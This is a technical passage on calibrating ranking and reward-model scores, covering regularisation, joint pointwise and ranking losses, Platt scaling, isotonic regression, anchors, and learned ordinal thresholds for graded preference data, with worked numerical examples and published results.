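A temperature has more effect once something else fixes the scale of the scores. *OneRank* (2026), which describes a recommendation system, uses a temperature in its ranking loss but not in the cross-entropy loss it adds to get calibrated probabilities. Both losses act on the same scores, so for a given difference in score, a lower temperature raises the probability that the ranking loss assigns to the higher-scored item coming first.

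Fang and colleagues note that a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared scores, guarantees a unique finite solution whatever the comparison results. Two free scores with a single comparison between them, each carrying a penalty of (λ/2)·s², settle at a gap of 2.1 when λ is 0.1 and 3.9 when λ is 0.01. The penalty also centres the two scores on zero. In this example, the comparison determines only which score is higher, and the size of the gap depends entirely on λ. Yan and colleagues found that penalising the network's weights instead of the scores didn't calibrate the scores by itself and could worsen the ranking.

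Reward models can also be trained with a penalty on the square of the mean reward (the score of a response) in a batch. The penalty's gradient is the same for every score in the batch, so it counters drift but doesn't limit spread. For example, rewards of 10 and −10 have the same mean as rewards of 1 and −1. If a batch happens to contain mostly good responses, its mean should be high, but the penalty lowers it anyway. A small coefficient limits this distortion and is usually enough to hold the average in place, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the pairwise loss.

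Early stopping does not set the zero point of the scores, but it limits their spread by ending training before the gaps become too large. The resulting spread depends on the stopping criterion. Suppose a model orders 90 per cent of held-out pairs correctly and all its gaps have the same size. The held-out loss is lowest, at 0.325, when that size is 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 90 per cent. If training continues until the gaps reach 5, the loss rises to 0.507 while order agreement remains at 90 per cent. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss therefore brings the average confidence close to the actual success rate, whereas stopping at the best order agreement does not control the spread.

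A system that trains continuously on new data has no stopping point. Yan and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on Google's search advertisements over five months of data. With the softmax loss alone, the average predicted click rate ended up 99.6 per cent below that of the production model, which used a pointwise loss. AUC, which measures how often clicked advertisements score above unclicked ones, was also 1.8 per cent lower. Rescaling the scores afterwards corrected the average prediction but could not improve the ranking.

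### Bounded scores

Computing the score from a bounded quantity rules out unlimited spread. In their grading system REC-CBM, Zhao and colleagues predict a probability for each rubric level and use the expected level as the score. With three levels, numbered 0 to 2, the expected level is

c = p₁ + 2p₂

This always lies between 0 and 2, on the same scale as the labels.

The pairwise loss does not fit this scale well. No gap can exceed 2, so no pair's loss can fall below ln(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.127. If the model predicts the levels of an incorrect and a partly correct answer perfectly, their gap is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.269 that widens the gap, although any widening would make the predictions worse. A training loss that levels off between 0.127 and 0.313 may therefore come from a model that predicts the levels well.

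Incorrect answers in the batch push a partly correct answer's expected level up, and correct answers push it down. If there are equally many of each, the loss is lowest at an expected level of 1. If incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by three to one, the loss is lowest at 1.76, which rounds to 2, so every partly correct answer would be marked as correct even though the order is perfect. Bounding the scores fixes the two ends of the scale, but the middle still depends on the mix of labels.

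The softmax that produces the probabilities weakens these pushes. For each level m, the network computes a raw number z_m, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. A small change in z_m changes the expected level at a rate of

p_m(m − c)

If the model gives the three levels probabilities of 1, 98 and 1 per cent, the rate for z₂ is 0.01, so a push of 0.269 reaches z₂ as 0.0027. With probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, the same push reaches z₂ as 0.067. The unwanted widening is therefore slower when predictions are confident. It still happens eventually if nothing opposes the push, because each small shift towards level 2 raises p₂ and weakens the damping.

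The same damping slows the correction of confident mistakes. Suppose the model assigns a correct answer, which belongs at level 2, a probability of 98 per cent for level 0 and 1 per cent for each of levels 1 and 2. Bounded scores limit the gradient from a pair to 0.88, and damping reduces even that maximum to 0.017 at z₂. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the observed level's probability, would give z₂ a gradient of 0.99. A ranking loss on expected levels therefore needs a pointwise loss beside it, and Zhao and colleagues train with both. The section on grading gives their results.

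A temperature also helps when scores are bounded, because they cannot grow to cancel it. With τ = 0.25, a correctly ordered pair with a score gap of 1 has a loss of 0.018, and the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.072, compared with 0.269 at τ = 1.

### Adding a pointwise loss

A joint objective adds a pointwise loss to the ranking loss:

L = (1 − α)·L_point + α·L_rank

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the ranking term. The pointwise loss ties each score to its own label, so a common shift is no longer free, and it usually limits the spread as well. If the pointwise loss is cross-entropy on unbounded scores, however, and the model can fit every label exactly, the spread still has no limit. Both losses then continue to fall as the scores grow.

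Sculley (2010) described an early version, called Combined Regression and Ranking, and tested it on large tasks, including predicting clicks on advertisements. The combined model often ranked as well as a model trained only for ranking and predicted values as well as one trained only for regression. When the event being predicted was rare, adding the ranking term could also improve the predicted values.

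A later explanation of the result for rare events is based on gradient size. *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) cites work showing that when clicks are sparse, unclicked items have vanishing gradients under a pointwise loss, and that a ranking loss counteracts this. For instance, if a model gives an unclicked item a 1 per cent chance of a click, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to its score is only 0.01. If a clicked item in the same list has the same score, the pairwise loss gives the unclicked item a gradient of 0.5, so the model keeps learning what distinguishes the two.

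With two label levels, the same scores can in principle minimize both the pairwise logistic loss and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the log-odds of label 1, and the pairwise loss is lowest at the log-odds plus any constant, so cross-entropy only determines the constant. Yan and colleagues derive the same combination by adding to every list an imaginary reference item whose score is always 0. An item with score s then has probability σ(s) of ranking above the reference. If every relevant item is treated as ranking above the reference and every irrelevant item below it, the losses from these extra comparisons add up to cross-entropy.

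With finite data and an imperfect model, some trade-off remains. Yan and colleagues combined cross-entropy with the softmax loss on Web30K, treating every grade above 0 as relevant. NDCG rose from 0.457 with the pointwise model to 0.500 with the softmax model, but log loss (average cross-entropy) also rose, from 0.586 to 2.66. The combination kept over 90 per cent of the gain in NDCG with a log loss of 0.601. On Istella, it kept about 80 per cent of the gain. In the Google advertising system, the combination raised AUC by 0.9 per cent over the pointwise model without changing the average predicted click rate, and Google put it into production.

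When Yan and colleagues trained on all five grades in Istella, with squared error as the pointwise loss, adding the softmax loss more than doubled the squared error, from 0.124 to 0.278, and raised NDCG only from 0.679 to 0.684. Squared error is lowest when the score equals the expected grade, while the softmax loss is lowest when the score equals a constant plus the logarithm of the expected grade, so one score generally cannot minimize both. This result matters most for grading, where the labels have several levels and the scores have to work as grades.

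Yan and colleagues also tried giving the network two outputs, one for each loss, and using only the pointwise output after training. The two losses then share the earlier layers but act on separate scores. On the five-grade version of Istella, this gave an NDCG of 0.691 and a squared error of 0.149, both better than with a single output. But on the two-grade version, its gain in NDCG was less than half that of the softmax loss.

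### Making the two losses agree

The softmax loss converts the scores in a list into shares, exp(s_i)/Σexp(s_j), and takes minus the logarithm of the share of each relevant item. If a list holds one relevant and one irrelevant item, this is the pairwise logistic loss. In longer lists, several items can be relevant, and the optimum changes. Bai and colleagues show that the softmax loss is lowest when each item's share is proportional to its probability p of being relevant, so s = ln p plus a constant. Cross-entropy is lowest at s = ln p − ln(1 − p). For two items with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the score gap that minimises the loss is 0.47 for softmax and 1.39 for cross-entropy.

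Their method, regression-compatible ranking, replaces exp(s) in the shares with σ(s). The ranking loss is then lowest when

σ(s_i)/Σσ(s_j) = p_i/Σp_j

Setting every σ(s_i) to p_i satisfies this condition and also minimises cross-entropy, so the two losses share an optimum. The original softmax loss conflicts little with cross-entropy when positive labels are rare. For click probabilities of 2 and 1 per cent, the softmax loss is minimised at a score gap of 0.693 and cross-entropy at 0.703. A pairwise logistic loss that leaves out ties already agrees with cross-entropy, so using σ(s) there is also unnecessary and would introduce a conflict.

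Bai and colleagues tested the method on three search datasets, with grades reduced to two levels. The table shows results for two of the datasets. Higher is better for NDCG and lower is better for log loss.

| Training loss | Web30K NDCG | Web30K log loss | Istella NDCG | Istella log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.4626 | 0.5996 | 0.6560 | 0.0612 |
| Softmax | 0.4578 | 23.77 | 0.6839 | 60.59 |
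| Cross-entropy and softmax | 0.4665 | 0.6239 | 0.6861 | 0.0643 |
| Regression-compatible ranking | 0.4680 | 0.6031 | 0.6900 | 0.0634 |

The compatible version improved both measures slightly on both datasets compared with the ordinary combination. On the third dataset, from Yahoo, it also had a lower log loss than cross-entropy alone (0.419 versus 0.430). Bai and colleagues chose the cross-entropy models by their log loss and the others by their NDCG, which favours each kind of model on the measure used to choose it.

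Differences between experiments can be larger than the differences in the table. On the two-level version of Web30K, the softmax loss scored 0.044 higher in NDCG than cross-entropy in Yan and colleagues' experiments, but 0.005 lower in Bai and colleagues' experiments. Both used three-layer networks of the same size, but processed the inputs and tuned the models differently. Published gains from a ranking term are therefore weak evidence of how much it will improve another model.

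In YouTube's search system, the ordinary combination raised NDCG by 0.15 per cent over cross-entropy alone but lowered AUCPR, a measure of how well predictions separate clicked from unclicked items, by 0.37 per cent. Regression-compatible ranking raised NDCG by 0.13 per cent and AUCPR by 0.22 per cent, but also slightly increased log loss. In a live test against the production model, it increased the click rate on search results by 0.66 per cent, and YouTube adopted it.

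Training isn't guaranteed to reach the common optimum, and *MLPlatt* (2026) reports less favourable results on data from Allegro, an online marketplace. Regression-compatible ranking ordered items about as well as a pure ranking loss, but its calibration error was much worse than that of the ranking loss followed by a fitted map, the approach of the next section.

*Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods, which change the data or the outputs instead of the loss function. One gives the network separate outputs for "click" and "no click", which provides a second number for resolving the conflict. Another compares each item with stored scores from the model already in use, so the program can shuffle the training data freely instead of loading items from the same query together.

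*CaliCausalRank* (2026) reports larger gains in calibration from an ad-ranking method that calibrates scores during training. On Criteo, a public dataset of ad clicks, the average difference between predicted and observed click rates was 0.031, compared with 0.046 for the best competing method, which was pairwise. AUC rose from 0.776 to 0.784. The method also changes how the model estimates an ad's usefulness, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of calibrating during training.

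### Choosing the weight of the ranking term

When there are more than two grade levels, giving the ranking term more weight can bias the predicted grades. Suppose markers would give an answer a 0 in 10 per cent of cases, a 1 in 80 per cent and a 2 in 10 per cent, so its true expected level is 1. The model trains on cross-entropy plus λ times the pairwise loss, and every pair compares this answer with a clearly incorrect one whose expected level is 0.

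| Ranking weight λ | Predicted expected level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.50 |

At a weight of 1, the bias is negligible for most purposes, but at 10 the answer is on the border between two grades. Pairs with correct answers would reduce the bias by pushing in the opposite direction, so the weight can be larger when a batch has balanced labels.

Yan and colleagues varied the weight of the ranking loss in experiments on Web30K. As the weight increased, the predicted values became steadily less accurate, while NDCG improved up to a point and then only fluctuated. A sensible choice is therefore the smallest weight at which order agreement on held-out data stops improving. If that weight already makes the values too inaccurate, separate pointwise and ranking outputs are worth trying, since Yan and colleagues found the pointwise output much less sensitive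 to the weight.

The search has to cover several orders of magnitude. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues tried 13 values of α from 0.001 to 0.999 on the public datasets and used 0.001 for YouTube. On the Allegro data, raising α in regression-compatible ranking from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered AUC from 0.650 to 0.636 and left the calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.038. Every run should record both order agreement and a pointwise measure on held-out data, because selecting by order agreement alone can favour a large weight without revealing that it has made the predicted values less accurate.

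A published weight can't be copied without checking how the program averages each loss. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues sum cross-entropy over all the documents in a list but divide the ranking loss by the sum of the labels. A list in Web30K has about 119 documents, so α = 0.5 in their formula is equivalent to about 0.008 in a program that averages cross-entropy over the list. Comparing the average size of the two losses' gradients with respect to the scores early in training gives a better starting point than the published weight.

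If no weight gives both a good order and accurate values, one model can be trained for the order and another for the values. Hallman, in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, calls the scores of a pairwise model for eBay's advertisements "individually meaningless" and uses only the ranks they produce. A small logistic regression combines an item's rank from the pairwise model with its score from a pointwise model to make a new prediction. In live use this raised the click rate without reducing advertising revenue.

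## Converting scores into grades or probabilities after training

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a separate function from its scores to grades or probabilities. An increasing function preserves the ranking. The pairwise loss contains no information about the grade or probability scale, so fitting the function requires more data, usually items that have both a score from the frozen model and a known grade or outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies this to reward models. A single reward isn't the probability that a response is correct, so a system that uses rewards to choose between models or to block unsafe output needs to calibrate them first.

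The labelled items used to fit the map should be new to the ranker. A ranker that has memorised its training items separates their scores more cleanly than those of new items, so a map fitted to the training scores will be too confident. Bai, Zhang and colleagues compared nine maps on advertising and shopping clicks. They split their data by date, training the model on the first three fifths, fitting the maps on the next fifth and testing them on the last.

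### Platt scaling

The simplest map for two-level labels is a logistic curve with two parameters, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines:

p = σ(a·s + b)

The slope a corrects the spread of the scores, and the intercept b corrects their zero point. In the previous section, answers with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 had scores of 3.39 and 2. Setting a = 1 and b = −2 recovers both probabilities. If longer training had doubled the scores to 6.78 and 4, a = 0.5 and b = −2 would recover the same probabilities.

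Fitting a and b is ordinary logistic regression with the score as the only input, and it takes little data because there are only two parameters. With 100 labelled answers, about half of them correct, the overall success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 400, the standard error is 2.5 points. The scores of correct and incorrect answers in the sample must overlap, because if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, the best slope is infinite.

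The calibration sample must also resemble the answers the model will grade. Suppose half the calibration answers are correct, but only 10 per cent are correct in use. If the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers each stay the same, only b has to change. It falls by ln 9, or about 2.20, so a score that corresponded to a 50 per cent probability of being correct now corresponds to 10 per cent.

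Platt scaling assumes that the true curve relating score to probability is a sigmoid. On a multiple-choice test with four options, students who guess are right a quarter of the time, so the true curve levels off at 25 per cent, while the sigmoid continues towards zero.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It finds the non-decreasing values that have the smallest squared error from the labels. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes them as follows:

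1. Sort the items by score and start with each item's label as its value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two into a pool and give both their average.
3. Repeat, treating each pool as a unit, until no value is higher than the next.

In the table below, the labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so they form a pool with an average of 1/2. This average is still higher than the fourth value, so that value joins the pool, which lowers the average to 1/3 and leaves no violations.

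| Score | Label | Isotonic value | Platt value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 3.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

The Platt column uses the best-fitting slope and intercept, about 1.14 and −3.19. For a new score between two old ones, Menon and colleagues suggest drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values, so a score of 3.45 gets 0.67. The original scores can break the ties that pooling creates. The same algorithm works on grades of 0, 1 and 2, where it estimates the expected grade.

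On these six answers, isotonic regression has an average log loss of 0.32, compared with 0.54 for Platt scaling. But it gives every answer scoring above 3.8 a probability of 1, based on only two answers. One incorrect answer above that score would make the log loss on new data infinite. Adding one imaginary correct and one imaginary incorrect answer to each pool avoids this, and changes the three probabilities from 0, 1/3 and 1 to 1/3, 2/5 and 3/4. The probabilities may then need pooling again.

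Platt scaling and isotonic regression can perform similarly when there are plenty of labels. Bai, Zhang and colleagues fitted both to 8.1 million advertising records. The calibration error, the average difference between predicted and observed click rates across bands of similar predictions, fell from 0.041 to 0.011 with Platt scaling and to 0.009 with isotonic regression. On the shopping data, it fell from 0.020 to 0.008 with both. Neither method changed AUC. Giving all items in a score band the same value reduced the error about as much, but it also created ties, which lowered AUC from 0.741 to 0.731 on the advertising data and from 0.635 to 0.524 on the shopping data. With only a few hundred labels, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice because it has only two parameters and is less likely to overfit.

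### From a good ranking to true probabilities

Menon and colleagues argued that a ranking loss followed by isotonic regression can recover the true probability of each item. Let η be an item's true probability of having label 1. The argument has three steps:

1. A ranker with the best possible AUC gives each item a score c(η), where c is some strictly increasing function.
2. With enough data, isotonic regression maps each score to the share of items with that score that have label 1.
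3. Because c is strictly increasing, all items with the same score have the same η. The share is therefore η itself.

The first step, ranking items by their true probability, is the harder one. A linear scorer can do this only if the true probability is an increasing function of some weighted sum of the features, though that function need not be a sigmoid. If the ranking is wrong, items with different probabilities can share a score. For example, if half the items at one score have a probability of 60 per cent and the other half 20 per cent, they all get 40 per cent, which is correct on average but wrong for every item.

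For imperfect rankers, Menon and colleagues state that the squared error on the training data can be brought down to at most

½ √(π(1 − π)(1 − AUC))

where π is the share of items with label 1. This bound can't hold in general. Random scores on a large balanced sample have an AUC of about 0.5, for which the formula gives 0.177. But no increasing map of random scores can do much better than predicting 0.5 for every item, which has a squared error of 0.25.

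The experiments compared logistic regression with linear scorers trained on the pairwise logistic loss. The three datasets covered follow-up errors on hospital laboratory results, a charity's mailing campaign and the classification of news articles.

| Task and measure | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, then isotonic | Pairwise loss, then isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, squared error | 0.0458 | 0.0461 | 0.0460 |
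| Charity, profit | $13,338 | $12,862 | $13,671 |
| News, squared error | 0.0579 | 0.0423 | 0.0419 |

On the news data, isotonic regression accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The pairwise loss added a further 0.0004, much less than the variation of about 0.002 between data splits. The pairwise loss did best on the charity data, but this was a single test set, on which AUC was almost the same for all three methods (0.616). In a simulation where the true probability jumped from a low level to a high one, isotonic regression greatly improved on plain logistic regression, and the pairwise loss added a little more. The experiments are good evidence for using a flexible map when the sigmoid has the wrong shape, but weak evidence that the scores should come from a ranking loss.

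### Cut-points between grades

When the output has to be a grade, cut-points can divide the range of scores. Three grades need two cut-points. The table lists nine answers in order of score.

| Score | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Cut-points at 1.35 and 2.45 give seven of the nine answers the right grade. No other cut-points do better, because the answers at 1.6 and 1.9 are in the wrong order, as are those at 2.6 and 2.9, and any cut-points will misgrade at least one answer in each pair.

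Hard cut-points treat an answer just above the line like one far above it. Ordered logistic regression instead estimates the probability of reaching each grade:

P(grade ≥ m) = σ(a(s − t_m))

For example, if a = 2 and the cut-points are 1.5 and 2.7, an answer with a score of 2.3 has an 83 per cent chance of at least grade 1 and a 31 per cent chance of grade 2. Grades 0, 1 and 2 therefore have probabilities of 17, 52 and 31 per cent, and the expected grade is 1.14. The next section covers fitting such thresholds to frozen reward models.

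Each cut-point needs labelled answers on both sides of it. If only ten answers out of 500 have the top grade, the highest cut-point depends mainly on those ten and on the best answers just below them. Choosing cut-points to maximise exact agreement may leave a rare grade unused, because using it would misgrade more answers from the common grades than it would correctly grade from the rare one.

If no individual answers have grades but the overall distribution of grades is known, the cut-points can be chosen to match it. For example, if half of all answers usually get a 0 and a fifth get a 2, the cut-points go at the 50th and 80th percentiles of the scores. But an unusually good class then gets the same distribution of grades as an ordinary one.

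### Anchoring to items of known grade

Anchors are items of known grade that the model scores alongside the new ones. One anchor fixes the zero point, and two with different grades also fix the spread. The first section described essays with grades 1, 2 and 4 and scores 5.2, 6.0 and 8.1. If the first and last are the anchors, a straight line through them gives the middle essay a grade of 1.83, close to its actual 2, and would give a new essay with a score of 7.0 a grade of 2.86. More anchors can show whether a straight line fits, and they average out errors in individual scores. If anchor scores are typically off by 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average of four scores is off by about 0.25.

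A simple way to convert a score into a grade is to choose the grade whose anchors (examples already labelled with that grade) have the closest average score. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested a version of this on texts labelled by sentiment. A language model, Qwen3-8B, compared each test text with five labelled examples from each class and chose the more positive text in each pair. The researchers then fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to these choices and assigned the test text to the class whose examples had the closest mean strength.

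Over three datasets, accuracy was 20.5 points lower than when the model named the class directly. Another method used the same comparisons, but its accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than with direct naming. It subtracted the test text's losses from its wins and divided the range of possible results into equal bands, one for each class. With 25 examples in five classes, a text from the middle class should beat the ten examples below it, lose to the ten above and break even with its own class, for a net result of 0. The ideal results for the five classes are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, which are the centres of the bands. This match depends on each class having the same number of examples.

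The Bradley-Terry version probably did poorly because of how it used the comparisons, since the win count did well with the same data. Every comparison involved the test text, so each example took part in only one. As a result, an example that won had no finite best strength, and one that lost had a best strength of zero. The fit did not use the known order of the examples' labels. Wang and colleagues also averaged strengths instead of scores, which are the logarithms of strengths, and this lets the strongest example dominate. For instance, two examples with scores of 0 and 4 have strengths of 1 and 54.6. Their mean strength is 27.8, which corresponds to a score of 3.3, while their mean score is 2. Scoring the examples with a trained model, or comparing them with one another as well as with the test text, avoids the first problem. Averaging the scores avoids the second.

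### Learning the curve from score gaps to win probabilities

The isotonic Bradley-Terry model corrects the probabilities for pairs, whereas the methods so far give a meaning to individual scores. Yamasaki starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, then applies the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to the observed win rates, sorted by score gap. If items that lead by 0.8 win 95 per cent of the time, the new curve can give them that probability, whereas the sigmoid gives 69 per cent. The curve has to be symmetric so that the two items' chances add up to 1. Yamasaki then refits the scores under the new curve and alternates between the two steps.

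Refitting the scores is harder than in the ordinary model because the problem is no longer convex, and too many rounds cause overfitting. Yamasaki therefore chose the number of rounds by cross-validation. The learned curve can also be flat at 50 per cent where the gap between two scores is near zero, in which case the model treats items that the data can't separate as tied.

The tests used pairs of players or teams that were absent from the training data. With 70 per cent of the pairs used for training, the squared error for men's tennis in 2025 fell from 0.267 to 0.263. For English football and American baseball it rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. The tennis data covered 457 players, who had played only 2,522 of their 104,196 possible pairings. The model also improved predictions for football and baseball when training pairs were scarce. In simulations, it helped only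 with small amounts of data when the sigmoid was the true curve, but it also helped with plentiful data when the true curve was different.

If the weaker side lost every training match in the lowest pool, the fitted probability of an upset there is zero. One upset in that pool in the test data then has a log loss of −ln 0, which is infinite. Yamasaki reports that the log loss on test data often could not be computed, and considers the model unsuitable for predicting win probabilities when log loss is the measure. Squared error stays finite, but it penalises a confident mistake by at most 1. Adding imaginary results to each pool, as described above, would keep the fitted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

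Pairs built from fixed labels make this problem worse. A model that orders all its training pairs correctly would produce a curve that jumps from 0 to 1, so the curve has to come from held-out pairs. Even a perfect curve doesn't determine the grades, because it depends only on the gaps between scores.

### Calibrating afterwards or training jointly

A joint objective, as in the previous section, tries to get the order and the values right in one training run. *MLPlatt* compares this approach with calibrating the scores after training, using 200 million search listings from the online marketplace Allegro. The ranker was trained with a loss related to LambdaRank's. A small neural network then learned to convert its scores into click probabilities, taking into account the context of the search, such as the phrase and the device, but no features of the individual products. A penalty on negative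 slopes kept the probability increasing with the score. It reduced the share of listings whose order noticeably changed from 2.2 per cent to zero.

The table gives the results on Allegro's data. Calibration error here is the average difference between predicted and observed click rates, computed separately for each type of device. The last row shows the variant of regression-compatible ranking with the lowest calibration error.

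| Method | Calibration error | Log loss | NDCG | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss, then Platt scaling | 0.0277 | 0.2970 | 0.5082 | 0.5671 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic regression | 0.0263 | 0.2965 | 0.5081 | 0.5671 |
| Ranking loss, then MLPlatt | 0.0021 | 0.2896 | 0.5082 | 0.6350 |
| Regression-compatible ranking | 0.0376 | 0.3060 | 0.5058 | 0.6501 |

MLPlatt's calibration error is about one eighteenth that of regression-compatible ranking, and its NDCG is slightly higher. Calibrating after training explains only a small part of the difference in error, since Platt scaling on the same ranker still had an error of 0.0277. Most of the improvement came from the context. A simplified version that used the context but had only a single layer after it had an error of 0.0061. The context lets the map raise or lower all the predictions in a listing together, which improves AUC across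 listings without changing the order within any of them.

Regression-compatible ranking still had the higher AUC. Applying the same context-aware map to its scores might combine the advantages of both methods, but *MLPlatt* does not report this combination. The results therefore support adding a context-aware calibration step, but they don't show that joint training is a worse starting point for it. *MLPlatt* also fitted the map to the ranker's own training data, which is less risky with 200 million listings than it would be with a few thousand graded essays.

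On public data from AliExpress, another marketplace, MLPlatt again had the lowest calibration error, at 0.0028. Platt scaling was close at 0.0056, but isotonic regression's error was 0.0709. Isotonic regression had done slightly better than Platt scaling on Allegro's data, so it's worth testing both on held-out items.

### What a monotone map cannot repair

If an incorrect answer outscores a correct one, an increasing map can give them the same value or make the model less confident about both, but it can't reverse their order. It also can't distinguish answers that have the same score.

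If the score scale shifts between questions, converted probabilities can be wrong even when the order within every question is perfect. Suppose the incorrect and correct answers to one question score 1 and 3, while those to another score 4 and 6. With incorrect answers labeled 0 and correct answers labeled 1, the labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 1. Isotonic regression on the pooled answers returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the correct answer to the first question and the incorrect answer to the second get the same probability. Reward models trained on comparisons within each prompt can have such shifts, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading their raw scores as absolute values.

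Subtracting the right constant for each question solves the problem if scores have the same spread on every question. The easiest constant to use is the question's average score, but subtracting it also removes real differences in quality between sets of answers. For example, if 90 per cent of answers to an easy question and 20 per cent of answers to a hard one are correct, both sets average zero after the subtraction and look equally good. Using a few anchors for each question avoids this but requires more marking. Another option is to predict the constant from features of the question, as MLPlatt does from the context. *Poolwise* (2026), which examines reward models used to select responses across prompts, cites a method that learns a constant for each prompt template and subtracts it from the rewards.

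A map that also uses item features can correct some errors in the order. The most flexible map in Bai, Zhang and colleagues' comparison increases with the score only among items with identical features. It raised AUC on the advertising data from 0.741 to 0.752 and cut the calibration error to 0.003. Such a map is in effect a second prediction model and can also introduce new ordering errors, so its ranking needs testing again on data not used to train either model.

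## Training reward models on graded comparisons

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Many datasets also record how strong each preference was. In the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators grade the first response against the second on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for about equal. Because annotators compare the responses directly, the grade, including a 0, doesn't have to be calculated from separate scores. The plain pairwise loss uses only the sign of the grade and ignores pairs graded 0.

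### Margins, weights and soft labels

Most attempts to use the grades adjust the plain loss by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three such adjustments. With g for the score gap, they are:

- margin loss: −ln σ(g − m)
- scaled loss: −w·ln σ(g)
- soft-label loss: −p·ln σ(g) − (1 − p)·ln σ(−g)

Meta tried the margin loss for its language model Llama 2, with m = 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The scaled loss comes from work on HelpSteer2, with weights w of 3, 2 and 1. Apple used soft labels, with p values such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades of preference.

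The table compares the losses on a pair graded "significantly better", with model score gaps of 1 and 4. A negative slope means training widens the gap.

| Loss | Loss at gap 1 | Slope at gap 1 | Loss at gap 4 | Slope at gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 2.127 | −0.881 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| Scaled, w = 3 | 0.940 | −0.807 | 0.054 | −0.054 |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 | 0.363 | −0.219 | 0.218 | +0.032 |

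At a gap of 1, the margin loss and the scaled loss both have roughly three times the gradient of the plain loss. At a gap of 4, the scaled loss has almost no gradient, while the margin loss has the same gradient as the plain loss at a gap of 1. The soft-label loss reduces the gap, because its minimum is at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. For the weaker grades, the minimum is at 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Soft labels therefore set a target gap for each grade, whereas the other two losses keep falling as the gap grows.

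The losses also differ in how they handle disagreements between annotators. Suppose one annotator calls response A significantly better than B, and another calls B slightly better than A. The plain loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. The other losses are lowest when A's score is higher than B's, by 0.41 with soft labels, 1.00 with margins and 1.10 with weights. The two verdicts give no reason to treat any one of these results as correct.

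Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the three losses comes from a model of how people choose a grade, so developers have to set the numbers by hand and reset them whenever the scale changes. The objection is weakest for soft labels, because repeated annotation of the same pairs could test their values. A value of 0.95, for example, implies that one comparison in twenty at that grade should go the other way.

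### Learning thresholds on the score difference

Afsharrad and colleagues instead apply ordered logistic regression, which the previous section used to turn single scores into grades, to the difference between two scores. Let d be the first response's score minus the second's, and z the annotator's grade. Six thresholds, ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, divide the possible values of d into seven intervals, one for each grade. The probability of a positive grade z is

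P(z) = σ(ζ_{z+1} − d) − σ(ζ_z − d)

where ζ₄ is infinite. A tie has probability σ(ζ₁ − d) − σ(ζ₋₁ − d), and the negative grades follow the same pattern on the other side. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed grade, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model.

If the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a difference of 1 gives these probabilities:

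| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 11.9% |

If the annotator chose grade 3, the loss is −ln 0.119, or 2.127. This equals the margin loss in the first table, because for the top grade the formula reduces to −ln σ(d − ζ₃). The top threshold is therefore a margin that the model learns from data. The middle grades have a threshold on each side. For grade 2, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.25, halfway between its thresholds of 1.5 and 3, and rises beyond that.

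These thresholds are symmetric about zero, so ζ₋₃ equals −ζ₃, and likewise for the others. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this symmetry must hold if swapping the two responses reverses the grade. The symmetry also halves the number of thresholds to learn. They also tested an asymmetric version, which allows for annotators who praise more readily than they criticise. Another loss they tested adds a logistic penalty for each threshold instead of computing a probability.

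Like the unbounded scores described earlier, the thresholds need a penalty to stop them growing. If every training pair already falls in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss. In the example, a grade-2 pair at the ideal difference of 2.25 has a loss of 1.026. Doubling everything lowers it to 0.454, and multiplying by ten lowers it to 0.001. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss.

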